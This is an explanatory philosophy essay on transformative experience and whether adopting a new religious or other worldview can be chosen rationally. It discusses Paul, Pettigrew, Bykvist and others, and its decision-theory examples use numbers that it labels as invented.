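# Transformative experience and the rationality of adopting a new worldview

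## What is a transformative experience, and when is a change of worldview one?

A transformative experience is one that changes both what a person knows and what she cares about, in ways she could not have worked out beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term its present meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, whose examples include having a first child, gaining a new sense and (in a thought experiment) becoming a vampire. Paul combined David Lewis's work on what only experience can teach with Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 argument that life's biggest decisions cannot be made rationally because they change the person who makes them. Philosophers and psychologists have debated Paul's account since.

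Much of that argument concerns preferences: what someone will enjoy, want or value afterwards. A religious conversion, or the loss of a faith, can also change what a person takes to be true and what she would accept as evidence for it. It is then hard to say which standards she should use to judge whether the change was good.

### Paul's two definitions

An experience is epistemically transformative ("epistemic" means related to knowledge) if a person learns something from it that no description, and no other kind of experience, would have taught her. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, adds that the kind of experience must be new to the person, so the same event can be epistemically transformative for one person but not another. She learns what the experience is like, which lets her imagine other experiences of that kind. Reading a surprising fact in the newspaper doesn't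 qualify, because someone could have told her the fact instead.

The clearest cases are small ones. Lewis had never eaten Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and he pointed out that no description would teach him the taste. Being told that it tastes somewhat like Marmite doesn't help someone who has never had Marmite either. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, uses the same example but grants that tasting Vegemite rarely changes anyone's life.

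Frank Jackson's Mary is the more famous case. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the story as an argument against physicalism, roughly the view that all facts are physical. Paul doesn't need that conclusion. Whether Mary gains a new fact, a new ability or an old fact in a new form, she could not have known what seeing red was like while she was still in the room, so she also couldn't tell whether it would delight or terrify her.

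An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Paul's 2014 book, which says that such an experience changes “what it is like for you to be you”. Paul means that the same person comes to have different fundamental concerns, not that she literally ceases to exist and someone else takes her place.

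A transformative experience is both epistemically and personally transformative. The standard religious case is Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until he experienced the risen Christ on the road to Damascus and became an apostle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reasonably treats this as more than an epistemic change, since Saul goes on to live a completely different life in the New Testament story. Saul did not choose the experience, so his case is not what L. A. Paul calls a "transformative decision", in which someone deliberates about whether to undergo the experience.

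*Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* (Ismael, 2019) argues that fewer experiences meet the strict definition of "transformative" than one might think. If the word only means "changed me in ways I couldn't predict", it covers a book someone happened to pick up at thirteen and a yoga class that ended a career at the CIA. Under the strict definition, a person can learn what an experience is like only by having it, as in Mary's case. Such experiences are rare, and most big choices fall into a grey area where imagination can give a person a partial idea of what the experience would be like.

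This objection applies especially to worldviews. A creed consists largely of sentences, which an outsider can read. Reading them may not show her how the world looks to someone who believes them, but it isn't obvious that she can't know this in the way that Mary can't know what it is like to see red. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports that some philosophers think transformation comes in degrees. That seems the safer way to describe changes of worldview, with the strict definition reserved for those that involve an experience unlike anything in the person's earlier life.

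### Credence, conditionalization and expected utility

Philosophers mostly argue about these cases with a few tools from probability and decision theory. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 thinks rain is less likely than not, and should consider 30 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Her credence in a dry day should be 0.7.

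Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns evidence E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. *A model of worldview formation* (Stenmark 2026) gives the example of Peter, an invented character who is not religious. A friend persuades him to go on a retreat of meditation and silent prayer, and towards the end he feels the presence of something divine. Back home, he decides that too little food and sleep had made him imagine it.

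The numbers in this example are not Stenmark's. Suppose Peter arrived with a credence of 0.1 that God exists, and thought that a person in his position would have such an experience with probability 0.6 if God exists and 0.5 if not, because hunger and silence can also cause such experiences. Then his old credence in "God exists and I have the experience" was 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and in "there is no God and I have the experience" it was 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once he has had the experience, only these two possibilities remain, so his new credence that God exists is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or about 0.12. His credence has barely changed, which is rational given what he believed beforehand.

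To choose between acts by expected utility, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Joshua Blanchard and Paul describe a person who is in the mood for science fiction and must decide between a space opera and a historical drama with better reviews. Suppose the space opera has a 0.6 chance of being good, which would be worth 10 to her tonight, and a 0.4 chance of being bad, which would be worth 2. Its expected utility is 6 + 0.8 = 6.8. The drama has a 0.9 chance of being good, but tonight a good drama is worth only 7 to her and a bad one is worth 1, so its expected utility is 6.3 + 0.1 = 6.4. She should therefore see the space opera.

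Their contrasting case is the choice between graduate school in philosophy and in theology. This is also a gamble, but either course may change her tastes and convictions, so it is no longer clear what values to assign to the outcomes, or whether those would be the values she holds now or the ones she would hold afterwards.

### Opinions, standards and the life built on them

Stenmark defines a worldview as a person's basic assumptions about who she is, what the world is like, what her place in it is and what she should do to live a good and meaningful life. Almost everyone has a worldview, religious or not, though it may be fragmentary and may never have been chosen. Stenmark's examples also include standards of evidence, which his definition does not list separately. The philosopher Hilary Putnam was a scientific materialist in the 1950s, and Stenmark reconstructs that outlook as the claims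 that nature is all there is, that matter is the basis of everything in it, and that only science gives genuine knowledge. The claim about science is a rule about what to count as evidence. A worldview is therefore better understood as a connected set of central beliefs, values and epistemic standards that guides how a person lives.

Sometimes a person changes only an opinion. Stenmark imagines Eve, a Christian whose brother dies just before his tenth birthday. She gives up the belief that God has a specific plan for every individual, but she stays a Christian. She need not have changed how she weighs evidence, since she may have applied the standards she already had to her brother's death.

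A change of standards is different. Suppose a woman at the retreat has the same experience as Peter and also started with a credence of 0.1 that God exists, but she puts the probability of such an experience if there were no God at 0.1, where Peter put it at 0.5. Her new credence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. Both have followed the rule, but they differ in how much weight they give religious experience. This could be called an ordinary factual disagreement about what fasting does to the brain, and sometimes it will be just that, since the line between an opinion and a standard isn't sharp. Now suppose Peter comes to weigh the experience as she does, having learned nothing new about fasting or anything else. Conditionalization can't describe that change, because the rule starts from his old conditional credences, and those are what has changed.

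Religious traditions often include such standards. Blanchard and Paul point out that two people who disagree about where the nearest coffee shop is will usually agree about how to find out, but a religion may require its own sources of knowledge, such as a scripture, a teacher, or perhaps a special faculty for perceiving God.

A change of worldview can also change how a person lives. Blanchard and Paul contrast a bare move from atheism to theism, which may leave a person's other beliefs, habits and values almost untouched, with becoming a religious person. They suggest the philosopher Antony Flew as a possible example of the bare move, because he came to believe in a God late in life but took up no religion. For someone who becomes religious, deciding what to believe is part of deciding who to become. They quote William James, who wrote in 1902 that to call a man converted means that religious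 ideas, once peripheral in his mind, now take a central place, and that religious aims have become “the habitual centre of his energy”. On James's account, the ideas may have been there all along, so conversion can transform a person's life while adding hardly any new opinions.

A person can also hold opinions for years that don't match how they live. Putnam wrote that in his materialist period he was both a thoroughgoing atheist and a believer, and that he “simply kept these two parts” of himself separate.

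### What makes a change a conversion

John Schwenkler, in *Risking Belief*, defines a conversion as an event that meets four criteria:

1. It changes some attitude of a person.
2. The attitude is, or essentially involves, a commitment to the world's being a certain way. Beliefs and intentions are commitments in this sense; credences, preferences and desires are not.
3. The attitude is central to the person's worldview or way of life.
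4. The new attitude is a considerable distance from the old one.

The woman at the retreat has not converted, on this definition. Her credence rose substantially, from 0.1 to 0.4, but she has not committed herself to anything. The bare theist's new belief is far from her old one, but she fails the test of centrality if nothing in her outlook or life depends on it. Although Eve's revised view of providence is arguably central, it is too close to her original view. The criteria don't require the event to be sudden, and Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that transformation can also build up gradually.

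The criteria do not mention new kinds of experience either, so a conversion need not be a transformative experience. Blanchard and Paul describe someone from a secular home who meets the philosophical arguments for God's existence for the first time and converts because of them. She has learned reasons that anyone could have told her. The convert who interests Blanchard and Paul may have no new information. She sees the same facts differently, and may be unable to think her way back into her earlier outlook. A change of worldview is a transformative experience when it is of this second kind and the person's core preferences, or her sense of who she is, change with it. Schwenkler is interested in what he calls doxastic transformation, a change in core beliefs that looks like an impairment beforehand and an improvement afterwards.

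### In what sense people choose a worldview

An obvious objection to the idea of choosing a faith or a political view is that nobody can believe at will. A woman offered a million pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain might want the money badly and still be unable to believe it. Schwenkler's explanation is that belief responds only to considerations that bear on whether the thing is true, and her wanting to believe it is not usually one of them.

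People do control what they read and watch, what they study and where, and whom they talk to, and these choices affect what they come to believe. Schwenkler calls this "managerial control", a term he borrows from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. One of his examples is a secret agent sent to infiltrate an extremist group. She completely rejects its ideology, but she has to consider that months of close contact with its members might soften her opposition. If that happens, it would be odd to say that she decided to agree with them, although she did decide to live among them knowing the risk.

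Practice works in a similar way. Blanchard and Paul describe a religious sceptic who is happy to read some natural theology now and then but refuses to try religious practice, because he suspects it would change his character and values in ways he cannot now approve of.

Choosing a worldview therefore means choosing an act (the retreat, the posting, the daily prayers) while knowing that it could change one's worldview. Expected utility at least has the right form for such a choice, since it ranks acts, not beliefs. Some conversions involve no choice even in this indirect sense. The philosopher Janet Soskice, whom Stenmark quotes, became a Christian after she suddenly sensed a loving presence while in the shower. As far as she knew, she had not been looking for God.

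AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Someone who comes to believe in this risk, or to dismiss it, may change her opinion about the future. She may also change how much she trusts forecasts and arguments about machines that do not exist yet, and what she does with her career, savings and friendships.

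## Why does L. A. Paul think such choices escape ordinary rational choice?

Paul begins her argument in *Vampires and life decisions*, a short piece for Oxford University Press, by imagining someone with a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. Vampires have intense new sense experiences and immortal strength, but they sleep in coffins, avoid sunlight and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All of this person's friends have already become vampires. They say they would never go back, and that they can't explain why to a mere human.

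Paul concludes that this person can't rationally choose or refuse to become a vampire on the basis of what it would be like, because she doesn't know what it would be like. Paul draws the same conclusion about having a first child. A woman isn't choosing rationally if she has a child because she imagines that she would love motherhood, or stays childless because she imagines that she would hate it.

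### The argument step by step

Paul has in mind a person who chooses by expected utility and does so consciously, by consulting her own values and credences. Krister Bykvist (2015), in his review of *Transformative Experience*, and Daniel Villiger (2024), in an overview that is also titled *Transformative Experience*, reconstruct the argument in similar ways. Applied to parenthood, it goes roughly as follows:

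1. To choose rationally, a person must assign a value to each possible outcome of each option.
2. When she is deciding whether to have a child, much of an outcome's value is its subjective value, which is Paul's term for the value of what it would be like for her to live that outcome.
3. She can assign a subjective value only by imagining herself living the outcome.
4. She can imagine this only if she has already had that kind of experience.
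5. She has never had a child, and nothing else in her life was that kind of experience.
6. So she can't assign a subjective value to having a child.
7. The missing value might be high or low enough to outweigh everything she does know about the outcome.
8. So she can't tell which option is better, and can't choose rationally between them.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Option | Value of money, sleep and career | Value of what it would be like | Total |
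|---|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Have a child | −10 | ? | ? |

She should have the child if the missing value is above 40 and should not if it is below 40. According to Paul, she cannot work out which from what she knows.

The filmgoer faced an ordinary gamble. She didn't know whether the space opera would be good, but she knew what a good or a bad one would be worth to her. The prospective mother doesn't know what having a child would be worth to her, so she has no value to multiply by a probability. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes this as a hole in the model where the value of the experience would normally go.

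The second premise makes the argument narrower than the vampire story suggests. Bykvist points out that Paul sets aside morality, virtue and objective value, and that she agrees a person could rationally refuse to become a vampire because they think it deeply immoral. Paul is interested in people who make big personal decisions by asking what each future would be like for them, an approach she calls a cultural paradigm and one common in the affluent West. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) note in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* that her conclusion holds only for people who decide this way.

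### When the preferences change too

Suppose a vampire found a way to convey exactly what his life is like. The human would no longer be ignorant, but she would still have to decide whose preferences to use when she puts a value on that life. In numbers (again invented):

| Option | By her human preferences | By the vampire's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 30 | 5 |
| Become a vampire | −20 | 80 |

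She should decline according to her present preferences, but if she accepts, she will be glad she did. More information about vampires won't settle the matter, because she is already fully informed in both columns.

Either problem can arise without the other. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know what it tastes like, but trying it won't change what she wants from life. A lapsed Catholic who vividly remembers her devout years knows what believing would be like, but may still expect that returning to the faith would change what she wants from life. Having a first child involves both problems, and Paul thinks the ignorance makes the change of preferences worse, because a woman who doesn't know what having a child is like can't predict how it will change her preferences.

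Paul uses an example about brain surgery to answer the argument that a human should become a vampire because vampires are happy. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy and content afterwards. That is no reason to have one, because the operation itself produces the contentment. Similarly, if the bite makes people enjoy being vampires, their happiness may not give a human any reason to become one. The example is extreme, since a lobotomy damages the patient's ability to judge her own life and having a child normally does not. It shows that later approval isn't enough to justify a choice, though such approval may still count for something.

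### Why the values must be her own

According to Villiger, critics have attacked the third premise most. A prospective mother could ask other parents, or read the psychological research, and put the answer in the empty cell. Paul agrees that experts can supply a value in this way, but she objects that the choice would then no longer be authentic. For a choice to be authentic in her sense, the person must assign the values herself, from her own point of view, by imagining the life in question. Villiger adds that Paul would not count the choice as authentic even if the correct value came to the prospective mother by a miracle.

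One of Paul's reasons concerns what people give up when they make such choices. She describes a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. Someone can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still won't know what seeing green is like. He will also lose something, because he learned to get around as a blind person, and his relationships with his wife and children will probably change. If he understood the life he was choosing, he could see why those losses were worth bearing, but a number that rates that life favourably doesn't give him that understanding.

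Paul's other reason is that such choices are about what kind of person to be, which people should decide for themselves. A woman who declines to have children may be choosing to remain who she is. Even if psychologists could show that motherhood would make her happier, that would not necessarily mean she was confused about her own good.

This is a good reason not to let experts make the decision, but it isn't a reason to ignore what they know. In the 2014 book, Paul describes Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally decides against it only because the evidence suggests that she would be better off childless, and Paul says that she gives up her autonomy for rationality. Bykvist answers, and it seems right, that if Sally wanted a child because she wanted to be happy, she is using the evidence to get what she wanted all along. Paul herself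 makes an exception where the science is very clear, and allows that a person can authentically refuse heroin without imagining what addiction is like.

Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, argues that Paul's definition of authenticity undermines her own argument. As Villiger explains the criticism, Paul requires imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes for a preference to be either rational or authentic. If so, someone without that acquaintance can be neither, so she doesn't face a choice between the two. Paul's solution is for people to decide on the basis of revelation, by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

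### Similar experiences and trained imaginations

Some philosophers deny that first-time parents know as little beforehand as Paul's argument requires. Elizabeth Harman, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that helping to raise a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a woman at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy says the same of babysitting, and the encyclopedia adds raising a cat as another example. Parents also tend to be short of sleep and money, which many philosophy graduate students have already experienced.

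Paul replies that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, Harman already knew what parenthood was like, and having a child was not transformative for her. This follows from Paul's definition, but it makes her conclusion much weaker. Parenthood now defeats rational deliberation only for people without a close enough experience, and it isn't clear how close is close enough. Randell, in *Familiar transformative experiences*, sees a related difficulty for Paul's critics. If people can imagine these experiences in advance, it is unclear in what sense the experiences are epistemically transformative.

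People can also be wrong about how much they know. Nomy Arpaly observes that the relatives of a depressed person sometimes don't believe his reports because they overestimate how well they can imagine depression. A woman who raised her little brother might likewise overestimate how well she can imagine motherhood. Arpaly blames such mistakes on poor imagination and doesn't think any experience is unimaginable in principle. This matters to the theory, but it may not help a woman who has to rely on her own imagination to decide whether to have a child.

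In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), Amy Kind argues that skilled imaginers can use "scaffolding" to imagine experiences very different from any they have had. Someone trying to imagine parenthood might start from an evening's babysitting, then imagine the child staying for a week, and then imagine that nobody is coming to collect it. On this view, some experiences are harder to imagine than others, but far fewer are impossible to imagine than Paul supposes. The method looks weakest for imagining a new sense, since there may be nothing similar to start from.

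Paul doubts that imagination can do so much. She gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what it was like to fight there because you have seen a graphic film about the war. The veteran would rightly object. But a decision doesn't always require that kind of knowledge. Someone who has seen the film may know enough to be sure she doesn't want to fight in a war.

Paul comes close to accepting this in the afterword to her book. According to Bykvist, she says there that only some features of an experience may matter to its value, so a person could know the relevant ones without knowing the whole experience. Someone who has gone without sleep, and has loved and looked after somebody vulnerable, may then be able to put a rough value on parenthood. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes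 no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This doesn't show whether either kind of prediction is good, but it counts against the idea that imagination fails in some special way for transformative outcomes. It would therefore be wrong to treat parenthood like Mary's first sight of red.

 

Parenthood looks like an outcome that is hard to value, while the strict argument keeps its force for vampires and new senses.

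### The believer and the sceptic

Blanchard and Paul apply the argument to worldviews with the example of a believer and a sceptic who disagree about God. The believer finds deep satisfaction in his faith and in the life of his religious community, and can't conceive of a relationship with God as anything but good. The sceptic sees no compelling evidence that God exists, and thinks there would be some if he did. He isn't unhappy about this, and the world seems more precious to him because he expects no afterlife.

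The believer replies that the sceptic has made up his mind too early. The believer appeals to what the philosopher Paul Moser calls "purposively available evidence", which God would give only to people whose attitudes and character suit the relationship that God wants with them. To find out whether such evidence exists, the sceptic would have to take up religious practice and be open to submitting completely to God. Descriptions would not be enough, just as they can't teach anyone how honey tastes.

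The sceptic refuses, and Blanchard and Paul think he can reasonably do so. He can't predict how he would respond to the experience. He also fears that it would corrupt his thinking, and that only the person he became would find apparent evidence for God. That person would have no complaint, which is part of what disturbs the sceptic now. All this could happen whether or not God exists.

The believer may likewise fear that if he tried living without God, he might become someone who no longer noticed that anything was missing. He may think that people fail to believe because sin has damaged a natural human capacity to sense God, and he may find the sceptic's life forlorn. Paul (2021) states the general difficulty in *The Paradox of Empathy*: a commitment to truth requires people to be open to evidence against their beliefs, but a transformative change might corrupt the mind that has to assess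 the evidence.

A human who dreads becoming a vampire is mostly afraid of having different tastes, whereas the sceptic is afraid of losing his ability to tell whether he is right. His refusal is therefore not just stubbornness. But anyone can have this fear, including a cult member who won't spend a month away from the cult, so the fear alone can't show that a refusal is reasonable. The sceptic's case is stronger because he is willing to read arguments for God's existence, which he can assess with his mind as it is.

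The believer's appeal to hidden evidence has a similar weakness. Any group can claim that its evidence appears only to people who join. Many such groups contradict one another, and nobody can join them all. The believer may be right about his own religion, but the sceptic needs some reason to try that one first.

### Does it matter how a true belief feels?

A worldview, unlike being a vampire, contains claims that are true or false. Someone who wants to know whether God exists doesn't obviously need to know what it is like to believe in him, just as a mathematician doesn't need to know how it would feel to believe a theorem before she checks the proof. If the person asking about God cares only about being right, she can give a true belief the value 1 and a false belief the value 0, and so fill in every cell of her decision table in advance. She then needs a credence that God exists, which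 has to come from evidence.

The claim that the missing value might outweigh everything else doesn't apply to belief either. Villiger defends it for decisions about how to live, where joy and misery count, but no amount of joy in believing something makes it more likely to be true.

Antti Kauppinen thinks Paul gives experience too much weight even in decisions about how to live. *What's So Great About Experience?* argues that experiences are valuable for their broadly hedonic quality (roughly, how pleasant or unpleasant they are), that people tend to overestimate how much their choices will affect this, and that other goods, such as achievement, matter more. In Villiger's summary, Kauppinen wants people to base life choices on something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and is consistent with their commitments.

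This seems too dismissive about parenthood, since many people have children partly because they want the experience of family life. It is more convincing about worldviews, where truth could well matter more than experience. But Kauppinen's advice still faces the problem of changing preferences. A conversion can change a person's commitments, so a rule of acting consistently with her current ones will tend to favour staying as she is.

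Not knowing how a worldview feels still matters when adopting it means adopting a way of life. If the sceptic starts praying and going to church, this could affect his marriage and friendships, so it makes sense for him to ask what such a life would be like. A bare theist, who adds one belief and changes nothing else, has much less need to ask.

If the experience is itself evidence, as the believer claims, then the sceptic lacks information about whether God exists as well as about what a religious life would be worth to him. He may still be able to reason about that information beforehand. Peter, on his retreat, could estimate how likely he was to feel a divine presence if God exists and how likely if God doesn't, without knowing what the feeling would be like. Those estimates were enough for him to conditionalize when the feeling came. This would have been harder if the experience had taught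 him something he couldn't have described even roughly in advance.

Paul's point about changing preferences applies more directly to belief. People judge outcomes by their preferences and evidence by their epistemic standards. If the sceptic's standards change along with his beliefs, he may come to be convinced by a case for God that he would have rejected a year earlier. Bykvist suspects that transformative choices are difficult mainly because they change people's deepest values, and less because people don't know exactly what the future life is like. That seems right, at least for worldviews.

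Unlike a human and a vampire, who could both be right about what is good for them, the believer and the sceptic can't both be right about whether God exists. One of them would be making a mistake if he converted, and neither can find out which by asking how satisfied he would be afterwards.

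## Can decision theory handle an outcome one cannot imagine?

The sceptic doesn't know what a religious life would be worth to him, but perhaps he could assign probabilities to its possible values, as he might with next summer's weather when booking a holiday. Several philosophers have answered Paul along these lines.

### Putting odds on a value

Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* starts with a bet on a coin toss. Pettigrew, who has never eaten Vegemite, gets a slice of toast spread with it if the coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He knows what losing £1 is worth to him, but he can't assign a value to eating the toast, just as someone who has never been a parent can't assign one to parenthood in Paul's argument.

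His solution is to divide the states of the world more finely. "Heads" becomes "heads, and Vegemite is worth 5 to me", "heads, and Vegemite is worth −3 to me", and so on. Each of these cells contains a number by definition, so what he doesn't know is now which state he is in. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ p(S and uᵢ, if I do A) × uᵢ(A and S),

where S ranges over the ordinary states and uᵢ over the utility functions he might turn out to have. He doesn't need to know what Vegemite tastes like to write down these possibilities, because they only specify how much he would value it. In a later paper, Pettigrew calls Paul's argument the Utility Ignorance Objection and this answer to it the Fine-Graining Response.

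Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend a year in a religious community, and that staying away is worth 5 to her. The numbers are invented:

| How the year goes | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | −20 | 0.4 | −8 |
| Fairly well | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Wonderfully | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Expected utility | | | 8 |

She should go, since 8 is more than 5. But if she moves 0.1 of probability from the best outcome to the worst, the total falls to 0 and she should stay at home. Moving anything over 0.0375 changes the answer. Hardly anyone could say whether her chance of a wonderful year is 0.20 or 0.16, so the calculation doesn't settle much. Either choice would probably be reasonable for her, but that doesn't mean reason has no bearing on the choice.

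### The mystery box

The Fine-Graining Response assumes that a person can have evidence about how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) defends this assumption with the example of a funfair attraction called the "Mystery Closet". Customers have an experience inside that is so rare that almost certainly none of them has had it before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have tried it and all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer should obviously go in, even though she has no idea what is in there.

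The same is true of bad experiences. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement doesn't know what it is like, but she knows enough to avoid it. Dougherty and colleagues also point out that if a missing value made rational choice impossible, people could make almost no choices rationally. A childless woman couldn't rationally accept a first date, for example, because there is a small chance it would lead to her becoming a parent.

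Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, makes a similar point about being mauled by a shark. Paul accepts that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled, although most have never tried it. Some of them might find it ecstatic, but nobody takes this possibility seriously. Friedman asks why the equally bare possibility that parenthood will be nothing like what other parents report should matter so much more. She thinks the problem is Paul's additional requirement that people form their preferences by imagining the outcomes. Decision theory requires only that people act on the credences and preferences they have. That seems right, although, as Friedman acknowledges, it won't help someone who has no preference yet.

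In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson agree that epistemic transformation is no general problem for rational choice, but they identify one type of person for whom it is. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, calls this person a "texture fetishist". Even if a crystal ball told him exactly how happy and rich he would be as a parent, how pleasant he would find parenthood, and how his child would fare, he couldn't decide, because he cares about precisely how the experience feels, apart from whether he would like it. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that nobody is rationally required to become one.

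The mystery box is an unusually easy case because all the customers agree. Dougherty and colleagues also imagine that half the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. A person with no other evidence should have a credence of 0.5 that she would like it, and whether she should try it depends on her attitude to risk. A year in a religious community is more like the durian than the box, and the stakes are much higher.

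### Where the probabilities could come from

Dougherty and colleagues list three sources of evidence about an experience one hasn't had. Two are other people's reports and observed behaviour. How far to trust converts' reports is a large, separate question. As for behaviour, anyone watching a dog race around a beach can see that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similarly, the woman could visit the community for a few days and see whether its members seem cheerful, exhausted or frightened of one another.

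The third source is similar experiences she has already had. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so someone who has always hated anchovies and soy sauce probably won't like it. The woman may know how she copes with silence, early mornings, shared kitchens and taking orders. She can't infer from this what prayer will be like after six months, but fairly ordinary things like these could account for much of what makes such a year good or bad.

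A statistic about other people can also mislead her if she differs from them in a relevant way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose that 50% of women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is going to decline one shouldn't put her own chance of finding the experience miraculous at 50%, and if she isn't sure whether she will decline, she doesn't know which figure applies to her. Someone considering joining a religious community may not even know which differences matter. If most of the people who flourished there half believed before they arrived, their success is a poor guide for a sceptic.

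Dougherty and colleagues call this the problem of sparse or messy evidence. They accept that it can make big decisions hard, but they say it is a familiar problem that has nothing to do with whether the experience is new. A doctor with few and conflicting studies of a drug faces it too. Not knowing what an outcome is like is different from not knowing which outcome will happen, and decision theory was designed for the second kind of ignorance. They are right about this, but Paul could reply that the two kinds often occur together in the choices she cares about. Bykvist advises asking people one trusts how the change affected them and why. For example, someone who hates choirs would find it useful to know that a friend loved the community for its singing.

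Paul objects mainly that relying on such evidence makes a choice inauthentic. Pettigrew answers with the example of a survey in which 70% of parents put a high value on being a parent and 30% a low one. With no other evidence, he might reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that he would value it highly. If he then learned that all the respondents had drastically different values from his in every other part of life, he would abandon that credence, whereas someone who was only following the majority would have no reason to. Pettigrew is using other people's responses to learn what he himself would value, which does not seem inauthentic.

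Anyone who chooses this way gives up basing her decision on imagining the new life, and for some people that will be a real loss. But she can still decide for her own reasons.

### Attitudes to risk

Under expected utility theory, a gamble is as good as its average outcome, but many people don't value gambles that way. *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023) shows that for people who dislike risk, dividing the states more finely can reverse a decision. In its example, a person doesn't know which of two sets of values she has or which of two ways the world will turn out, and the four combinations are equally likely. Remaining childless is worth 0 in all of them. Becoming a parent is worth 1 on the first set of values however the world turns out, and either 25 or −7 on the second, depending on how it turns out.

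Suppose she assesses a gamble by taking the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it. Squaring makes her cautious, because it shrinks the weight of improvements she isn't sure of. On the first set of values, parenthood is worth 1. On the second, it is worth −7 + (0.25 × 32) = 1. So whichever values she has, she should become a parent. But if she puts all four possibilities in one table, as the Fine-Graining Response recommends, parenthood is worth −7 + (0.5625 × 8) + (0.0625 × 24) = −1, and she should remain childless, a reversal that can't happen with ordinary expected utility.

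For a cautious person, then, treating ignorance of her own values as one more uncertainty about the world can change what she ought to do. It also matters in the example of the religious community, where the same cautious rule makes the year worth −20 + (0.36 × 30) + (0.04 × 50) = −7.2, well below the 5 she gets by staying at home.

*The value of risk in transformative experience* raises a different worry, about the utilities themselves. A standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses a person's preferences between gambles to work out how much she would value each outcome if she were sure to get it. But someone who chooses to transform risks regretting it or becoming a person she now finds morally objectionable, and the paper argues that such risks matter in themselves. If so, the values of sure outcomes don't capture everything that matters to her choice. The sceptic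 who fears for his judgement might reasonably mind living with that danger for a year, even if he comes through unharmed.

### Outcomes that cannot be listed

So far, the woman has known the possible outcomes. The year could go badly, fairly well or wonderfully. But it could also go in a way she has never considered and may not have the concepts to describe.

Bykvist points out that orthodox decision theory allows only a limited kind of uncertainty. A person may not know whether it will rain, but the theory assumes she knows that it will either rain or not, and what will follow in each case. Economists and decision theorists have more recently studied "awareness of unawareness", in which someone knows there are important possibilities she can't yet grasp. For example, she might expect science to produce new technologies without being able to say what they will be. Bykvist reads Paul's book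 as a contribution to this work. Villiger likewise cites Katie Steele and Stefánsson (2022) for the idea that transformative experience is one case of the more general problem of how to act rationally when one's awareness of the possible outcomes is going to grow.

University is an everyday example. University mission statements seem to promise that students will be transformed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2020 paper by Paul and the economist John Quiggin in connection with them. A student enrols partly to encounter ideas that will change her mind, and she cannot list them all in advance.

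Pettigrew's method still partly works here. The possible values are numbers, so the woman can assign probabilities to them even if she can't describe everything that might produce them. But she now has much less evidence for those probabilities. Adding a row for "something I haven't thought of" is a simple way to see how much this matters.

Suppose she gives this row a probability of 0.1 and reduces the others in proportion. The year is now worth 7.2 + 0.1v, where v is the average value of the surprises. That is more than 5 as long as v is above −22, so she should go unless she expects surprises to be dreadful. If the new row has a probability of 0.3, the year is worth 5.6 + 0.3v, and she should go only if v is above −2. So she can ignore what she can't foresee if it is unlikely enough, but otherwise she needs some idea of whether surprises tend to be good or bad for her. Her record with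 earlier upheavals, such as a first job or a move abroad, is some evidence, though it is weaker the less they resemble this one.

This also gives her a reason to prefer acts she can undo. She could go for a week first, and she could keep her flat. Villiger mentions Arvan's more general suggestion that people should cultivate resilience because life can't be planned beyond a certain point.

Unawareness also creates a problem for belief, because conditionalization only moves credence among possibilities a person has already considered. Suppose the woman arrives with a credence of 0.1 in the God she heard about at school and 0.9 in there being nothing divine, and in the community she meets a conception of God that fits neither description. She has no earlier credence in it to revise, so she has to take some from the other two, and conditionalization doesn't determine how much.

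### Choosing in order to find out

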